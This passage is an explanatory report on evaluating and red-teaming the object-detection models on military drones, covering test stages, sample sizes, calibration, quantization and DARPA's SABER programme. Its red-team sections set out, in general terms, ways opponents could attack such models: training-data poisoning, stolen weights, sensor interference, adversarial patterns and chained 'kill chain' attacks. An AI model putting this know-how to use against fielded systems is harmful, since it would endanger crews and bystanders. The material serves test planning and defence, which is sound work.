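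The center is also changing the sensor. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to ‘see’ farther through advanced UAS optics* describes a lightweight telescope that gives small drones sharper images at long range, for use with the same recognition software. A vehicle that covered 10 pixels through the old lens may cover 30 through the new one, with a narrower strip of background and different blur. The model may well do better, but the team worked out the distances in its statement and the counts in its coverage table for the old lens, and has to redo both before relying on them.

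## Measuring accuracy and reliability before any attack

To check whether a model meets its statement of operating conditions, testers start with cheap tests on stored images and work up to flights, which are few because they are expensive.

### From stored images to flights

The tests usually run in the order below. A failure at an early stage saves the cost of the later ones.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
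|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from flights and places that the training set lacks | Recall, precision and confusion between classes in each combination of conditions | Errors in conditions that the images lack |
| The same images with simulated haze, blur or noise | Which disturbances do most harm, and roughly at what strength | Whether real haze has the same effect |
| The quantized model on its own onboard computer | Accuracy lost in quantization, delay, memory use and power draw | Faults in the camera, or the effect of errors on the flight |
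| Hardware-in-the-loop: the onboard computer connected to a simulator | How late or wrong outputs change the vehicle's path | Faults in any part that the simulator replaces |
| Flights or drives | How the whole system works in one place and one kind of weather | Rare failures, and conditions that did not occur that day |

Passing one stage of testing is weak evidence that a model will pass the next. *Moving Like a Human* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2026) trained a standard detector, YOLOv8n, to find people from the air. The main test clips showed computer-generated people pasted into drone video that was new to the model. On these clips the detector's average precision was 88.6%, with an overlap requirement of only 0.25. On real aerial photographs from VisDrone it was 10.3%, even though the training data included other VisDrone photographs. The people in the photographs were smaller,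 which explains part of the drop. The model had probably also learned features of the artificial people, since the same software made the training and test clips.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator supplies what the sensors would measure. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) lists delays, sensor noise and slow actuators among the problems such a test can reveal. In *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026), a workstation renders the camera's view and sends it by network cable to a Jetson computer, which runs the model and returns flight commands. Testers can then see whether the model fits in the Jetson's memory and whether heat slows it down.

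The drone can even fly during such a test. In *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation*, a real drone flew indoors while its vision model received rendered images of the sea. The flight movements and computing delays were real, but the onboard camera was not used, so the test could not reveal focusing faults or blur from vibration.

*Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), similarly separates tests of the model alone, the model within its system, the people who work with it, and whole missions against realistic opponents. Department of Defense guidance makes a related division between testing during development, covered by the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and operational testing, covered by *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).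 The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that a module's technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. For example, a new detector could gain five points of mAP by detecting vehicles that the operator would have spotted anyway.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 vehicles. Its recall in the test is 90%, but another 100 vehicles would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall. With n trials, a measured share p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

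(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a model finds 90 of 100 objects in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 83% to 94%, so the test does not establish that the model meets a 90% requirement. The model would have to find 96 of the 100 for the whole interval to lie above 90%. If it finds 900 of 1,000, the interval narrows to between 88% and 92%.

The quadrotor statement requires 90% recall in each combination of conditions, and its coverage table has 36 cells. At 100 vehicles per cell, the test needs 3,600 vehicles. Even if the true recall is exactly 90% everywhere, the model will probably detect 84 or fewer of the 100 vehicles in one or two cells by chance. A low result in a cell is therefore a reason to collect more data there before retraining the model.

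Measuring rare failures takes more trials. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. About 300 trials without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. If one failure occurs, the same 1% claim takes 473 trials. Requiring 299 trials without a failure also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing.

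These formulas assume independent trials, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. For flights of m frames each, the effective number of independent frames is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the within-flight correlation. It is 0 if frames from one flight are no more alike than frames from different flights, and 1 if every frame in a flight gives the same result. Twenty flights of 300 frames make 6,000 frames, but with ρ = 0.5 they are worth 6,000 / 150.5, or about 40. If the model is right in 90% of them, the interval runs from 77% to 96%. Treating all 6,000 as independent would give 89% to 91%, which is far too narrow. Filming ten times as long on each flight would still leave the effective number at 40, whereas 40 flights of 150 frames would raise it to about 80.

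Testers who do not know ρ can use a cluster bootstrap. They draw whole flights at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original test, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores forms the interval. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) used this method to check whether 16-bit numbers made length measurements less accurate than 32-bit numbers did. They had 50 greenhouse images of seven cucumbers, and drew cucumbers instead of images. The average error grew by 0.06 centimetres, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.137, which suggests a small but real loss of accuracy. But a second test, which randomly swapped the two versions' results for each cucumber, gave a p-value of 0.11, too high to rule out chance. Seven cucumbers are too few to settle the question, and more images of the same seven would hardly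 help.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Imagine a drone that searches empty countryside and cuts its images into 10,000 tiles an hour, of which five contain a vehicle. The model has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it reports a vehicle in one of every thousand empty tiles. In an average hour it makes 4.5 correct reports and 10 false ones. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share π of tiles that contain a target, precision is

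rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

which is 31% here. Two out of three alarms are false, although the model is right about 99.9% of empty tiles.

For nine out of ten reports to be correct at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.005%, or one tile in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, they would have to test about 60,000 independent empty tiles without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate. Datasets of mostly vehicle pictures don't contain enough empty tiles, so the team needs hours of video of empty scenes.

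Jafari and colleagues ran their own small person-detection model on 4,200 frames without people. It produced 0.338 false boxes per frame at a confidence threshold of 0.3, 0.012 at 0.5, and none at 0.7. Even 0.012 per frame amounts to about 1,300 false boxes an hour at 30 frames per second. At 0.7, the true rate could still be as high as about 77 an hour even if all 4,200 frames were independent, and they came from only three videos. At the lowest threshold, a video full of swaying plants had more than three times as many false boxes as either of the others.

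The full system also tracks each detection and checks whether it moves like a person. At the 0.3 threshold, it still locked on to something 24 times in about two minutes of video without people, a rate of roughly 720 times an hour. The paper notes that two minutes is a small sample, and that in normal use the operator picks the person to follow, so the drone would not lock on by itself. Anyone planning to let it search unattended would need a much longer test.

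### Confidence scores and the choice of threshold

A confidence score of 0.8 looks like an 80% probability, but it is one only if the model is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the boxes with scores near 0.8 are correct. To check this, testers sort the boxes into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its precision. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) explains why they bin boxes instead of whole images: a detector can return hundreds of boxes per image. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

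D-ECE = Σ (boxes in bin / all boxes) × |precision in bin − average score in bin|.

| Boxes in bin | Average score | Precision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 300 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

In this invented example the D-ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.12, and the model is overconfident in every bin.

D-ECE depends on which boxes are counted. Some detectors return many extra boxes with very low scores, which distort the average. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024), researchers have therefore often measured only boxes with scores above 0.3. D-ECE values calculated with different cut-offs are not comparable. As *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, a missed vehicle has no score, so a well-calibrated model can still have poor recall. The same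 review reports that detectors based on deep neural networks are miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

Recalibration fits a simple curve that converts raw scores into realistic probabilities, but the curve can fail outside the data used to fit it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested how well two detectors' scores could predict whether a region of an image was free of objects. For one region size, a two-parameter curve called Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002. For other sizes, the same curve left the error about as large as before. A detector itself gives no probability that a region is empty, so an operator cannot turn the absence of boxes into a statement such as "this field is 95% certain to be clear".

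If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold follows from the losses assigned to a miss (C_miss) and a false alarm (C_false). A box with probability p of being correct is worth reporting when the expected loss from ignoring it, p × C_miss, is greater than the expected loss from reporting it, (1 − p) × C_false. The threshold is therefore C_false / (C_false + C_miss). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.05.

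If the scores are uncalibrated, testers can instead count the errors at several thresholds. The next table uses the search with 10,000 tiles and five vehicles an hour. The harm from errors is in units of one false alarm, and the error rates are invented.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Misses per hour | False alarms per hour | Cost if a miss counts 5 | Cost if a miss counts 20 | Cost if a miss counts 200 |
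|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 0.5% | 0.2 | 50 | 51 | 54 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | 20 | 110 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.02% | 1.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 32 | 302 |

The threshold with the lowest weighted error total is 0.7 when a miss has a weight of 5, 0.5 when the weight is 20, and 0.3 when it is 200. A threshold of 0.7 may suit a routine road survey, and 0.3 may suit a search for survivors, provided that someone has time to check 50 false alarms an hour. *AITE Overview*, from the US standards institute NIST, lists a weighted error score of this kind for a 2026 test in which models must recognise public safety events in images.

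The team should choose the threshold on one set of images and measure the resulting error rates on another. If it uses the same images for both, the rates will look better than they are.

### The Pentagon's open test tools

CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) develops free software for many of these tests. CDAO had found that military testers lacked experience with AI, that tools did not transfer well between programmes, and that few tools reproduced realistic operating conditions. JATIC covers tests of the model alone, initially focusing on image classification and object detection, because such tools can serve many missions. It does not cover hardware-in-the-loop tests or flights.

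MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) is the common interface. It defines five kinds of component: a dataset, a dataloader that delivers the data in batches, an augmentation that alters the data, a model and a metric. Once a tester has wrapped a detector in this format, any compatible dataset or metric should work with it. Type-checking software finds missing or wrongly typed functions before the test starts, but it cannot find every mistake. For example, some detectors need colours in the order blue, green, red, while most images store red first. Both orders have the same format, so the check passes, and the detector may then perform badly because red and blue are swapped, even if the model itself is sound.

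DataEval finds corrupt images and suspicious labels in a dataset, and measures how evenly the recorded conditions occur. It also uses results from different amounts of training data to predict how much more data would help and where accuracy will level off. This can save a team from paying for flights that bring little improvement. The toolkit includes drift detectors for use after the model is fielded.

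The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters test images to imitate weather and sensor faults. Some of its functions simulate the physics of lenses and detectors, so before buying a stabilised camera mount, a team can estimate how much vibration a model tolerates.

XAITK, the Explainable AI Toolkit, produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a detection. One method covers small areas of the image in turn and records how much the detection score falls, which can reveal that the model is relying on the background instead of the object. Each map explains a single detection and gives no error rate, so maps are most useful for investigating failures that other tests have found. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, which develops both XAITK and NRTK, describes plans to combine the two tools so that testers can see what a model was relying on when haze or blur made it fail.

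Checkmaite, a package maintained by OpenTeams, runs these tools from one place. Its version number, 0.2.0, suggests that it is still early in development. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* describes a store that keeps results as searchable records, which makes it easier to compare model versions. HEART, the programme's tool for adversarial attacks, is for red teams.

CDAO also warns, based on its own test work, that a team will almost certainly split its data wrongly at first, so the team should keep some in reserve. The team's first choice of metrics will probably be wrong too.

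### Reading a haze sweep

A sweep applies one disturbance at increasing strength and records how the score falls. RichardWebster and Veenhuis demonstrate one with NRTK in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*. They ran a small YOLO11 detector on a single VisDrone photograph, where it reported 15 cars, five people, two trucks and a motorcycle. They used these 23 boxes as the reference. As a check, they scored the unaltered image against it and got the expected mAP of 1.0. They then applied haze at 30 strengths, from factor 0 to 2.7.

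The mAP fell almost linearly as haze increased, reaching zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Small objects disappeared well before medium-sized ones. The suggested wording for a test report is that the model handles light haze, loses small and background objects at a factor of about 1.0, and needs mitigation or further training above 1.5.

mAP gives each class equal weight, so losing the only motorcycle lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.75, while losing one of the 15 cars lowers it by about 0.02. The reference is the model's own detections, so the curve shows how much the output changes, and a car that the model missed in clear air never counts as a miss.

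Foreground objects probably stayed detectable in heavier haze than distant ones because they were larger. RichardWebster and Veenhuis attribute the difference to a depth map that put the densest haze near the horizon, but their published code for the sweep supplies no depth map. According to NRTK's *Demonstrating Fog/Haze Perturbations*, the software treats the scene as flat without one, and without a sky colour it only lowers the contrast.

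A haze factor must also be converted to a visibility distance before a pilot can use it. In the usual formula for haze, the share of contrast that remains at distance d is e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% remains. If NRTK's factor corresponds to 3d/V, a factor of 1.5 for a vehicle 250 metres away means a visibility of 500 metres. The quadrotor statement excludes fog, and the crew could use this conversion to decide when haze is thick enough to ground the drone. The team should check the result against a few flights in real haze.

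To inform an actual decision, testers would run the sweep on labelled images from many flights, plot recall at the chosen threshold separately for near and far vehicles, and find where recall drops below 90%. Random disturbances need repeated runs. In the same demonstration, up to 275 simulated water drops on the lens produced a noisier curve than haze did, because the effect depended on where the drops landed.

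Test images should come from the vehicle's own task. When Karimov and colleagues reduced the contrast of everyday photographs by 30 to 60%, most of the detectors lost less than 2% of their score. On the haze curve, however, a 50% reduction in contrast would lower the score by roughly a quarter if the usual formula applies.

### The quantized model on the onboard computer

These results may come from a full-precision model on a workstation, so testers have to repeat the accuracy tests with the exact model package on the vehicle's own computer. In measurements from 2025 and 2026, accuracy losses from quantization ranged from almost nothing to complete failure.

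*Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (Le, Szczepanski and Poreba, 2026) converted three sizes of detector to use only whole-number calculations. This is stricter than ordinary 8-bit conversion, which leaves some steps at higher precision. The smallest model's strict mAP scores were as follows.

| Test images | Before conversion | After conversion | After further training |
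|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO), all objects | 42.0 | 36.0 | 37.9 |
| Everyday photographs, small objects | 22.1 | 17.7 | 19.0 |
| Aerial photographs (VisDrone), all objects | 15.0 | 7.8 | 10.9 |
| Aerial photographs, small objects | 6.6 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

The model lost 14% of its score on everyday photographs from COCO, but 48% on aerial ones and 65% on small objects seen from the air. A drone team that relied on the COCO result would badly underestimate the loss. Further training with simulated rounding recovered less than half of the loss on aerial photographs. Model size was a poor predictor of that loss, since the middle-sized model lost 23% and the largest 40%.

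The calibration step that sets the range of the 8-bit values can affect accuracy more than the reduction to 8 bits does. The small person detector of Jafari and colleagues had an average precision of 70.2% at full precision and 69.4% at 8 bits. With the standard calibration method, the same 8-bit network scored 36.1% and gave no error message. That method averages the range over many batches of images, which cut off the rare large values that encoded the biggest bounding boxes. Recording the true minimum and maximum solved the problem.

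Kaur and colleagues found that converting their entire YOLO26 network to 8 bits made it 2.4 times as fast, but it then detected nothing in any image. They traced the failure to the layout of the network's output, which combined box coordinates (up to 640) with confidence scores (up to 1) and used one scale for both. With 255 steps, the smallest step that can cover the coordinates is 640 / 255, or about 2.5, so a confidence of 0.85 rounds to zero. No choice of calibration images can change this. Leaving the final part of the network at full precision restored the detections but reduced the speedup to 1.4 times. The same fault may explain why the 8-bit litter detector's class scores were all zero.

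Image classifiers give mixed results as well. In *UAV-Assisted Real-Time Disaster Detection Using Optimized Transformer Model* (2025), the 8-bit version's accuracy was within about 0.3% of the 16-bit version's, but it ran slightly slower. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) tested three 8-bit methods. None beat 16 bits on both speed and accuracy, and one produced a classifier that was right only 15% of the time. Where memory allows, 16-bit numbers are the safer starting point, and a team should move to 8 bits only after measuring a benefit on its own hardware.

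Disturbances can add to the loss from quantization. With moderate image noise, the largest detector tested by Karimov and colleagues lost 27% of its score at full precision and 35% at 8 bits. The smallest lost about 60% at both precisions, so the choice of model mattered more than the number format for that noise. Blur affected the 8-bit and full-precision versions of most sizes about equally. A team that has run its haze or noise sweep on the full-precision network should repeat it on the quantized one.

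Testers can check whether the workstation and the onboard computer give the same results by running the same stored images on both. They should compare the results image by image, because averages can hide differences. When Kaur and colleagues ran a cucumber detector on the same images on a laptop and a Raspberry Pi, the bounding boxes from the two computers matched almost perfectly, but the outlines around each cucumber overlapped by only 82% on average and 45% in the worst case.

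The replay should also run at the power setting and temperature of a real flight. On a Jetson Orin Nano, lowering the power limit from 15 watts to 7 left the measurements unchanged but made the work take 2.4 times as long, so processing each cucumber took 73% more energy. The Raspberry Pi ran for 30 minutes without slowing down and reached 53 °C, well below its 80 °C throttling threshold. But the laboratory was at 21 °C, and a closed drone housing in summer sun can be much hotter. The quadrotor statement has no row for air temperature, and a heat test can't have a pass mark without one.

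## Planning a red-team assessment

A red team could try to make a model fail in thousands of ways, but the owner would learn little from most of them. The red team and the vehicle's owner therefore agree on a plan before the first attack. The plan specifies which opponent the red team will imitate, what access the team will have, which parts of the system it may attack, what effect it will measure, what safety limits apply and who will see the findings.

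### The opponent and its resources

A red team without a specified opponent tends to use the attacks its members know best. A plan for the quadrotor that searches the countryside for vehicles might describe three opponents.

| Opponent | Resources | What it can learn about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who want to stay hidden | Paint, nets, trees and a few hours | That a drone is looking for them |
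| An armed group | A drone of the same type, a printer and several weeks | How the model responds to the group's own vehicles |
| A state | Captured drones, specialists, a contact at a supplier and many months | The weights, the preprocessing code and perhaps some training data |

The quadrotor's statement of operating conditions covers only the drivers as opponents. A model that fails against the state's specialists still meets the statement, but the owner may keep the quadrotor out of areas where such specialists are active.

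An opponent that has no aircraft can still use a stolen key to impersonate a drone in a network. *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) examines drones that train a shared model over a radio network. In its scenario, the attacker starts without knowing the network's layout and could take the necessary credentials from a captured drone, the supply chain, an insider or an insecure wireless update.

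Crews often lose small drones, so the plan should estimate the chance of capture separately. If the opponent recovers a drone on 2% of flights, the chance that it has at least one is about 51% after 35 flights and 87% after 100. A single captured drone can expose the model on every vehicle that carries the same package. Encryption may prevent this, so the plan should also state whether the red team has to break the encryption or is given the weights.

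### Access levels

With white-box access, the red team knows the model's weights and how the software prepares each image. Gray-box access gives it partial knowledge, such as the type of network or some of the training data. With black-box access, the team can submit inputs and see the outputs. With hidden-box access, it can only observe what the vehicle does.

The red team's level of access should match the opponent's. In the quadrotor example, the drivers have hidden-box access, the armed group has black-box access if it can run its own copy of the drone, and the state may have white-box access.

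Testing the same attack with and without access to the model's weights shows how much the owner depends on keeping them secret. Suppose a printed pattern makes the model miss a vehicle on 80% of passes when the red team has the weights, and on 30% when it does not. A lost drone could then expose the weights and raise the failure rate by 50 percentage points, so the owner might plan to replace the model after any loss.

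### Entry points, from the landscape to the onboard computer

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) identifies eight points at which an opponent could attack a military vehicle's AI. Bastian manages SABER, a red-teaming programme at DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The eight points apply to the quadrotor as follows.

| Entry point | What the opponent has to reach | Possible result |
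|---|---|---|
| Scenes that the owner will use for training | A place where the drones film | The retrained model has learned something false |
| The sensor | A position within sight or radio range of the drone | Blinded or altered images |
| The connection from sensor to data store | A radio link or cable | Missing or changed recordings |
| The training database | The owner's or supplier's network | False examples or labels |
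| The model during development | The training or packaging computers | Changed weights |
| The data feed to the running model | The vehicle's software or links | Late or corrupted inputs |
| The model's responses | A vehicle or copy that the opponent can probe | Knowledge that helps a later attack |
| The scene in front of the camera | A place where the drone will fly | Missed, invented or mislabelled objects |

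Bastian says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work has focused too much on the model and too little on this whole chain. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticizes generative AI red-teaming for the same reason and proposes separate assessments of the model and of the system around it.

A one-week assessment can't cover all eight points well. The team should choose among them by how easily the named opponent could reach each one and how much harm would follow, and should leave time to test combinations. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for proposals, gives the example of breaking into software to extract a model's weights, then using them to strengthen a later attack by another route. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill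 chain.

*SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on sensors, finds that interfering with a sensor often fails to change what the AI recognises, because neural networks tolerate noise and limited corruption. Testers should therefore record the interference and its effect on the model separately.

### A mission-level effect

Suppose the red team tries 40 times to disturb the quadrotor's camera. It visibly alters the image in 30 attempts, and in 12 of those the detector loses a vehicle for several frames. The tracker compensates for the missing detections in nine of the 12, so the vehicle disappears from the operator's screen in only three. The success rate is 75%, 30% or 7.5%, depending on which stage the team counts. The mission-level rate is 7.5%, because the quadrotor's task is to mark vehicles for an operator.

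An attack can also hurt the mission without lowering recall. If decoys cause 30 false alarms an hour and the operator needs 40 seconds to check each one, the checks take up 20 minutes of every hour. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the consequences of such errors.

The plan also needs enough runs without an attack, under the same conditions, for comparison. For example, a drone might complete eight of ten missions without an attack and five of ten with one. If the attack had no effect and the 13 successes fell at random among the 20 missions, the attacked group would still have at least three fewer successes than the other group 17% of the time.

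### Safety limits and stopping rules

Attacks on a moving vehicle can injure people, so the plan includes written rules of engagement. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend that AI red teams adopt the formal rules that software-security teams already use. The Department of War's manual for security tests during development, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), has reviewers check the rules before a test, including the lists of what the team may and may not attack. The team must also confirm that its tools won't cause unintended harm, unless the test is meant to be destructive. Programmes have to budget for test vehicles they can restore or afford to lose.

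CNAS argues that safety policies for tests should reflect the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew. A falling quadrotor can still hit somebody, though. Its plan might include these rules:

- A safety pilot can take control at any time through a link that the red team may not touch.
- The drone lands if it leaves the test area, or if anyone without a role in the test enters it.
- The red team keeps radio interference within the frequencies, power and hours that the range has approved.
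- After any tampering test, a technician reinstalls the approved model package and checks it before the next flight.

The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes runtime assurance among its test methods. A separate safeguard monitors the vehicle and takes control when the vehicle reaches a limit. The red team should not interfere with the safeguard during flights, but can test it in a simulator.

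A stopping rule also helps the team report accurately how often an attack works. If an attack works once in ten tries on average, a team that makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. If the team stops after a success and reports only that, the owner cannot tell whether the failure is rare or routine. The team should fix the number of attempts in advance and report them all. The Department of War requires testers to record every deviation from the plan, and does not let them change the plan on the grounds that they already know a component will fail.

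### Who sees the findings

Software owners usually fix a flaw before they disclose it. Sinha and colleagues point out that AI systems often contain flaws that no patch can remove, which changes the priorities for disclosure and repair. A pattern that hides vehicles from the quadrotor may keep working for months until a retrained model is ready, and anyone who obtains the full report could use the pattern until then.

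The plan can limit this risk by giving people only the information they need. Crews need to know when not to rely on the model. Developers need the images it failed on. The person who approves the model needs the success rates, the number of attempts and the access level behind each result. The attack files can stay in a restricted store.

The red team should withhold a few attack patterns from developers so that the next test includes some the model has not been trained on. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires an independent test dataset that developers never see, and the same reasoning applies to attacks. If developers retrain the model on all the red team's patterns, repeating them will show only that the model has learned them.

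### SABER's teams and exercises

DARPA's SABER programme is the most detailed public plan for a red-team assessment of AI on military vehicles. It starts from the observation, stated on its web page (*SABER*), that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see the model's inner workings. On a battlefield, an attacker must first gain access and then contend with weather, glare, movement and changing angles.

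The claim is compatible with physical tests outside military operations. *FlyTrap* (2025), for example, includes attacks on commercial drones that use a camera to follow a person. Red teams also work in the field during other military exercises, such as the Robust Artificial Intelligence Test Event.

The programme has three kinds of team. Research contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. Blue teams provide existing vehicles and support the experiments. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and evaluates the results. Combining these roles is a weakness because DARPA scores the whole red team, including its government members, who therefore help grade their own attacks. A separate white team would avoid this.

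The red team gets no passwords, preinstalled backdoors or model weights in advance. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the team will receive general information about each vehicle and that the experiments will compare white-, gray-, black- and hidden-box access. So some runs will presumably test whether the team can gain access, and others will test what it could do if it already had access.

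An attack is in scope only if it works through the AI, for example by changing the sensor input or the weights so that a vehicle steers wrongly. Taking over the steering directly is out of scope. The red team also has to deal with several sensors at once, and DARPA plans to test how much an attack's stealth matters. The programme does not develop defences, although the blue teams will receive feedback.

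| | Ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
|---|---|---|
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the average speed on the way to a goal | Reduce the share of missions that succeed |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar (laser ranging) and radar | Cameras, possibly thermal |
| Light | Daylight or other ambient light, plus the vehicle's own | Ambient light only |
| Approach | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

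Each exercise lasts nine months, with week-long experiments in months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In month 1 the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline, and from month 3 it adds the contractors' new ones. DARPA hypothesizes that the new tools make a red team more effective. The design cannot fully test this, because the team will also become more familiar with the vehicle and the site. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would show how much of any improvement came from practice.

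DARPA originally expected the SABER programme to start in November 2025. BAE Systems' contract is dated 1 February 2026, according to the award notice (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026), and is worth $3.9 million (Military Aerospace, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical-world attacks and take part in field tests. If the programme started in February and keeps to its schedule, the ground exercise will run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise will end in November 2027.

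No results from either exercise were public by early December 2026. Detailed results may stay classified, because DARPA must approve any publication and participants in the experiments need a Secret clearance. Others can copy or criticise SABER's method, but SABER has so far provided no public evidence about how well the attacks work in the field.

### Testing SABER's score

SABER rates its red team with one number:

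R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C), where P = N / B.

B is the vehicle's performance without an attack, and N is its performance under attack. T and C are the attack's time and cost, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θP, θT and θC add up to 1. A lower P means more damage, so R rises as attacks become more effective, faster or cheaper.

Suppose an attack slows a ground vehicle from 20 to 12 km/h, so P = 12/20 = 0.6. With T = 0.5, C = 0.3 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the denominator is 0.3 + 0.125 + 0.075 = 0.5, and R = 2.

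A chart in Bastian's slides lists N for the drone exercise as the mission failure rate, which reverses the ratio. The next table assumes that the drone completes 80% of its missions when it is not attacked, and keeps the same time, cost and weights.

| Missions completed under attack | P using the success rate | R | P using the failure rate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no effect) | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.25 | 3.08 |
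| 40% | 0.50 | 2.22 | 0.75 | 1.74 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 3.81 | 1.13 | 1.31 |

If N is the failure rate, a useless attack gets the best score and the most damaging attack gets the worst. In the text above the table of targets in the call for proposals, DARPA defines P as performance with the attack divided by performance without it, a ratio between zero and one, so N should be the success rate under attack. The chart probably describes what the red team is trying to increase. The table doesn't show which rate DARPA intends, because it lists only the required rise in R over the baseline: 10% by month 3, 20% by month 6 and 40% by month 9.

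The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, but 1/R falls as the danger grows. In the ground-vehicle example, a better attack that slowed the vehicle to 4 km/h for the same time and cost would lower 1/R from 0.5 to 0.3. R rises with the danger, but it leaves out how likely an opponent is to attack and what harm would follow.

Even with the ratio corrected, an "attack" that takes no time, costs nothing and has no effect scores as high as the attack that slowed the vehicle by 40%. It has P = 1 and T = C = 0, which gives R = 2 with the same weights.

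The 40% target has a similar flaw. If time and cost stay the same, raising R from 2 to 2.8 means slowing the vehicle to about 6 km/h instead of 12. The red team could also reach 2.8 by cutting time and cost by 71% each, without slowing the vehicle any further. A cheaper attack matters because more opponents could afford it, but someone deciding whether to field the vehicle needs to know whether the attack slowed it more or only became faster and cheaper to carry out.

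DARPA intends the score to show trade-offs between damage, time and cost, so the simplest remedy is to report all three beside R. Scores from the two exercises won't be comparable, because DARPA will set the scales for time and cost after each baseline and may change the weights. Average speed also doesn't reflect some failures, since a vehicle that an attack sends down the wrong track at full speed still has P = 1.

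### Cooperative and adversarial assessment

In a cooperative assessment, the owner gives the testers the weights, documents and help from the developers. In an adversarial assessment, the red team starts with only what the named opponent would have. The Pentagon already uses the two in sequence for software security, and Bastian proposes doing the same for AI.

| | Cooperative, with full access | Adversarial, without access in advance |
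|---|---|---|
| Finds | Weak points in the model and their causes, including some that an opponent would need months to discover | Whether an opponent could get in and deliver an attack, and how the crew responds |
| Misses | Obstacles between the opponent and the weak point, and the crew's reaction to a surprise | Weak points that the team had no time or luck to find |
| If every attack fails | The model probably resists the methods tried | The model may be robust, or the team may have run out of time |

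Suppose an adversarial team has seven days and spends five of them trying to break into the quadrotor's update system. If the team fails, the owner learns something about the update system but little about the vision model, which the team had only two days to attack. A cooperative team could spend all seven days on the model, but would not find out whether anyone can break into the update system.

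Doing the cooperative assessment first lets developers fix obvious faults before the more expensive adversarial one. At least some of the adversarial team should be new, because people who have seen the weights can't set that knowledge aside. When one test combines both kinds of work, as in a purple-team exercise, the Department of War requires planners to keep them from interfering with each other. For example, if a developer tells the crew about an attack during the test, the test no longer measures whether the crew would have noticed it.

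A model that keeps changing needs more than one round of red-teaming. The slides in the Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies' *Cognitive Autonomy* recommend adversarial testing throughout a system's life, from development to deployment. A team could repeat the cooperative tests for every retrained model, and the adversarial tests when the vehicle, its links or the opponent changes.

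### Whether full access exaggerates the risk

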